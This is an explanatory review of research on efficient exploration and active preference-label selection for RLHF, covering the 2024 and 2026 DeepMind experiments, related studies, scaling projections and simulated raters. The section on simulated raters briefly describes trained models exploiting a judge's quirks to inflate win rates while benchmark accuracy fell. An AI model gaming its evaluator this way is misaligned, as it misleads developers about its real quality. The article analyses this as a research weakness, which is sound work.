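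However, their bound includes a factor of $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty's weight. Li and Yan note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, worked best with a weight of about 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02 the factor is $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee would have little practical use. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids such an exponential factor by exploring deliberately, and a practical version of its method outperformed standard methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead guarantees a limit on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of the problem.

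### Tests that retrain the language model

The 2024 experiment did not show whether the chosen comparisons would also be good data for retraining a language model. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues tested this in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), using an ensemble ENN similar to the team's. For each prompt they collected responses from 30 language models, chose a pair and had another language model judge it. They used the resulting data to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

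| Selection method | Fine-tuned model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Both of the team's 2024 methods produced worse fine-tuned models than random selection. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling identified good responses but often paired two strong ones, and DPO learns little from a pair with no clear difference in quality. Their reversed version pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen in these ways outperformed those trained on 60,000 random ones.

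These results limit how far the 2024 finding generalizes. Double Thompson sampling helps an agent find the best of 100 responses, which was the goal in the earlier experiment, but the comparisons it chooses aren't necessarily the best training data. Measuring uncertainty also can't explain all of the new methods' benefit, because DeltaQwen gave the best fine-tuned model without it. DeltaQwen pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model and labels the large model's as better. However, it did poorly for reward models and lost much of its advantage with training methods other than DPO.

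*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent gain from active selection in DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its selection method made each cycle of querying and updating take about 20 times as long. The method chose prompts by how varied the language model's responses were, which doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The study is therefore weaker evidence against ENN-based methods than the results from *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

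Other researchers have combined the two 2024 methods. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a method with an adjustable balance between Thompson sampling and choosing the most uncertain comparison. In *AERO* (2026), Singhal, Huang and Fayek use Thompson sampling to pick one response, then pair it with the response whose comparison to it has the highest variance.

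*AERO* also uses the ensemble to decide whether a prompt needs a label from the rater. Each network selects the best of 20 responses. If the networks are split, the system requests a label; if they largely agree, it uses their prediction as the label. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method requested 18,300 labels, compared with 27,300 for SEA, an earlier active method, and 38,400 for DPO with newly generated responses. It matched SEA's score on a separate test of response quality and beat DPO's. This comparison was a single run, and the feedback was again simulated. In repeated runs on a smaller model, requesting the same share of labels at random did worse, which suggests that the networks' disagreement identifies the more useful prompts.

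The team's next algorithm, presented in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both the language model and the reward model as feedback arrived, whereas the 2024 work had updated only the reward model. It went back to choosing pairs by infomax's maximum-variance rule, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024.

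## The 2026 experiment: matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

In March 2026 the team presented an algorithm that trains the language model itself as feedback comes in. With fewer than 20,000 choices from a simulated rater, it matched the win rate that a conventional form of RLHF achieved with 200,000. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports this result and projects that the reduction in choices needed would grow to a factor of 1,000.

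### Setup

The team started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. The model had already learned to imitate example responses but had not gone through RLHF. The prompts came from an internal collection that the paper describes as routinely used for post-training, which adapts a model after its initial training on text. They covered a much wider range of topics than in the 2024 experiment, including writing, coding, summarization, math and science. The team used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

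As in 2024, a human feedback simulator chose between two responses to each training prompt. The team built this one on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma. The choices arrived in batches of 64, so a full run of 200,000 took 3,125 batches.

The win rate now compared the trained model's own answers with the original model's on the 1,000 evaluation prompts. A model that had learned nothing would score 50%.

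### Online updating and exploration

The team compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of responses | Pair sent to the simulator | When the models update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Original model | Two random samples | After all choices are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest retrained model | Two random samples | Every 25,600 choices, restarting from the original weights |
| Online RLHF | Current model | Two random picks from 16 | After every 64 choices |
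| Information-directed exploration | Current model | Most uncertain pair from 16 | After every 64 choices |

Offline RLHF improved as it received more choices, but the other three did much better, and information-directed exploration did best.

The last two algorithms differ mainly in how they pick the pair, so the gap in their performance mostly reflects what exploration adds. Information-directed exploration also scores responses with a small multilayer network instead of a single linear layer, but the team found this change did not help the other algorithms.

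The gap between offline and online RLHF is harder to interpret because online RLHF collects responses from a model that keeps improving, trains the language model on different pairs, and uses a modified update rule. The team quantifies the saving only for the full algorithm, so the factor of ten combines the benefits of online updating and exploration.

The tenfold saving is also measured against offline RLHF, the weakest of the four methods. The team notes that periodic retraining was already known to improve on offline RLHF. A developer who retrains periodically would therefore save less than tenfold, though retraining from scratch takes more compute as the intervals shorten. The team says earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

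One of the paper's examples is a math problem about a person who would have walked 20 km farther at 14 km/h than at 10 km/h. The offline model set up the right equations, made an algebra mistake and answered 33.33 km, which wasn't among the options. The model trained with information-directed exploration divided the extra 20 km by the extra 4 km/h to get five hours, and correctly answered 50 km. The team chose examples that were simple and extreme, so these examples don't show how common such differences are.

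### The affirmative nudge

After each batch, the online algorithms first update the reward model on the new choices. They then use the reward model to train the language model. For a response $Y$ compared with another response $Y'$, the main part of the language model's update is

$$\left(p(Y \succeq Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(Y)$$

Here $p(Y \succeq Y')$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers $Y$. The gradient term is the direction in which to change the language model's weights $\theta$ to make $Y$ more likely. A positive reinforcement signal (the number in parentheses) makes the model more likely to write $Y$, and a negative one makes it less likely. A second part of the update pulls the weights toward a running average of their recent values, which limits sudden changes.

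The team calls the small positive constant $\epsilon$ the affirmative nudge. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, which the paper calls "tanking". A developer can avoid this by going back to a version saved before the collapse or by lowering the learning rate, but in the team's tests both gave worse results than the nudge. With the nudge, the algorithm did not collapse, and the learning rate did not have to be lowered.

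The team does not explain why the nudge works, but the formula suggests a reason. The algorithm uses every pair in both orders. Suppose the reward model gives $Y$ an 80% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.3 for $Y$ and −0.3 for $Y'$, which sum to zero. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, they are +0.35 and −0.25, which sum to 0.1. The sum is twice the nudge for any pair, because the two chances of winning always sum to 1.

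On this reading, the nudge makes the model slightly more likely overall to write the kinds of responses it already writes. Even a response with a 47% chance of winning gets a small positive signal. That could matter because making a response less likely shifts probability to other text, which may be worse. The team does not test this explanation.

The reward model also mattered. When the team updated the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model, it did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF.

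### Choosing the most uncertain pair

To estimate uncertainty, the team added 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model. Each pair has a fixed prior network and a trainable one, and their outputs add up to one plausible score for a response. All the pairs share the reward model's main body, so they increase its parameter count by well under 5%.

For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. The algorithm has the simulator compare the two responses whose predicted chances of winning vary most across the small networks. This rule is almost the same as infomax. Unlike information-directed sampling, information-directed exploration doesn't weigh information against lost reward.

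The team doesn't explain why it returned to a rule that had lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024, and it reports no test of double Thompson sampling in the new setup. Two differences between the experiments may account for its success:

- The 2026 candidates came from a language model that kept improving, so there may have been fewer poor responses to waste questions on.
- The 2024 agent only had to find the best response. The 2026 algorithm also trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, so it benefits from scoring poor responses accurately.

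Melikidze and colleagues found that infomax produced a better reward model than double Thompson sampling, which is consistent with the second explanation.

The paper illustrates the rule with a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least uncertain pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between them would teach the model almost nothing. The most uncertain pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

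However, the team produced this example with the networks' initial weights, before training them on any choices. The disagreement therefore reflected differences between the texts rather than gaps in what the model had learned about preferences. Choosing dissimilar responses might provide part of the benefit, but the four-way comparison does not include a method that does only this.

### The projected thousandfold gain

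The team expects its algorithm to match, with one million labels, what offline RLHF would achieve with one billion. To make this projection, it fitted the following curve to the win rates of each method:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the curve crosses 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of labels $n_{\text{off}}$ that offline RLHF needs to match the new algorithm at $n$ labels. The gain in data efficiency is then

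$$\frac{n_{\text{off}}}{n} = \frac{a_{\text{off}}}{a}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{b/b_{\text{off}}-1}$$

The gain grows with the number of labels if the new algorithm has the larger exponent, and would stay constant if the two exponents were equal.

The headline figures imply that the new algorithm's exponent is about 2.2 times that of offline RLHF. Increasing the new algorithm's labels 50-fold, from 20,000 to one million, corresponds to a 5,000-fold increase for offline RLHF, from 200,000 to one billion. At these exponents, the gain grows about 15-fold for every tenfold increase in the new algorithm's labels.

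The measured gain of ten is much better supported than the projected gain of 1,000. The offline experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000, and small errors in the exponents can greatly change the result. If the ratio were 1.8 instead of 2.2, the gain at one million labels would be about 230.

The curve also depends on the assumption that both methods keep approaching a 100% win rate. The win rates in the 2024 experiment leveled off, and a 9-billion-parameter model may have a ceiling too.

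Other research supports a different curve for offline data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They found that the improvement in reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the language model is allowed to move far enough from its starting point. Going from 200,000 to one billion comparisons would then increase the improvement by only about 30%.

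The DeepMind team's curve implies faster growth, roughly in proportion to the logarithm. If Aouad and colleagues are right, offline RLHF would need even more than a billion labels, and the projected gain would be too low, provided the new algorithm stayed on its own curve. Their theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without information about the rewards, so it can't be used to predict whether the new algorithm would stay on that curve. It is therefore unclear whether the 1,000-fold figure is more likely to be too high or too low.

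### Simulated raters

Simulation made the experiment practical. The team developed all four algorithms by trial and error, and paying people for hundreds of thousands of new choices at each attempt would have been very expensive. A simulator also applies the same standards to every algorithm and produces choices immediately, whereas human raters would have to finish each batch of 64 before the next update, thousands of times.

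The team defends the simulator on the grounds that it is much larger than the model being trained. Its choices therefore reflect more complex behavior than the trained model can produce, and the same may be true of human choices. This makes it less likely that the algorithm succeeded only because the simulator was easy to imitate. But a large simulator's preferences can still differ from people's, and the paper doesn't report how often the two agree.

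A further weakness is that the same simulator provides the training feedback and judges the result, so a model could raise its win rate by learning to exploit the simulator's quirks. Oh and colleagues observed this with a small, weak judge. Some of their models had win rates above 90% while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger judges led to milder trade-offs, so a drop this large is less likely with a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Still, the team reports no results from a second judge or a standard benchmark that could rule it out.

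Singhal and colleagues did use an outside judge as well as the training judge for their related method, with mixed results. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method beat earlier ones under both judges. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it led for most of training on the training judge's scores, but the outside judge's scores were too close to show which method was better.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which Van Roy co-wrote, raises a more basic objection to the way RLHF models choices. Standard models assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two. If people are equally likely to prefer "dog" or "cat" as a pet, a standard model gives each a probability of one half. When "feline" is added, the model gives all three a probability of one third. In reality, "feline" would take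 choices from "cat" and leave "dog" at one half.

Xu and colleagues showed that this can reverse what a reward model learns. Their simulated raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. The reward model learned this preference when each question offered one answer from each model, but it did worse than random guessing when each question offered three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The three GPT-4 answers split the 70%, getting about 23% each, so the single GPT-3.5 answer looked more popular at 30%.

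They write that the flaw is "not pronounced" when raters compare two responses and a reward model learns from the results, as in the 2026 algorithm. The objection still applies to the simulator, which generates choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, the same formula the reward model assumes. Real raters may not follow it, so in this respect the simulated task is easier than learning from people.

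### Reactions and use in products

No one appears to have independently replicated the experiment. The team says it did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce its results. The prompts are internal, and the paper leaves out details such as the size of the nudge, so another group could test the general approach but not repeat the experiment exactly.

The newsletter The Weekly Salt, in its review *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, considers the improvement within the simulator solid but is more cautious about whether the projected scaling would hold with real annotators, different prompts or stronger models. That seems fair, since the tenfold reduction in labels was measured, but with only one model and one simulator.

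There is also little public evidence that Google uses the technology. The claim on Van Roy's Stanford University page does not identify the products or which of the team's methods they use. The 2026 paper mentions no product. The team used prompts from an internal post-training collection, which shows that it had access to Google's development resources but is not evidence that a product uses the algorithm.

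### Superhuman ingenuity and safe superintelligence

Both language-model papers connect efficient exploration to AI that surpasses people. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues wrote that efficient exploration might bring superhuman ingenuity "much, perhaps decades, sooner". They argued that judging an idea is easier than having it, just as the solution to some mathematical problems is hard to find but easy to check. A language model might generate millions or billions of ideas, one of them ingenious. With enough feedback, people could identify that idea even if none of them would have thought of it, and the model could then build on it. Efficient exploration would reduce the feedback needed.

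The argument depends on raters recognizing an ingenious idea when they see one, and on a reward model learning to do so with very few errors. If one idea in a million is ingenious and the reward model misclassifies one in 10,000 ordinary ideas as ingenious, it will select about 100 ordinary ideas for every ingenious one. The 2024 experiment tested the much more modest task of selecting the best of 100 responses to everyday requests.

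In the 2026 paper, the team calls efficient exploration "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence". They argue briefly that more informative data would help models learn new capabilities faster and also learn the human preferences that should guide how those capabilities are used.

The second half of that argument is a plausible reason to expect a safety benefit, since a developer with a limited number of careful human judgments would want to get the most from each. But the first half means that the same methods could also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. The team does not argue that safety would benefit more, and it did not test safety. A higher win rate means that the simulator picked the model's answers more often, but it does not show how the model would behave when raters can't detect a problem.

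The team proposes several extensions but does not test them in the paper. The algorithm could choose informative prompts as well as responses. For longer conversations and for AI agents, whose actions can have delayed consequences, the team suggests adding a model that predicts future rewards, following earlier work by Marklund and Van Roy.

Another proposal is AI-assisted feedback, in which an AI system helps people compare responses too complex for them to judge alone. A person might check an AI-written explanation of why one response is better, or judge a debate between AI systems. This proposal qualifies the 2024 argument because its premise is that judging advanced work may itself become too hard for people without help.
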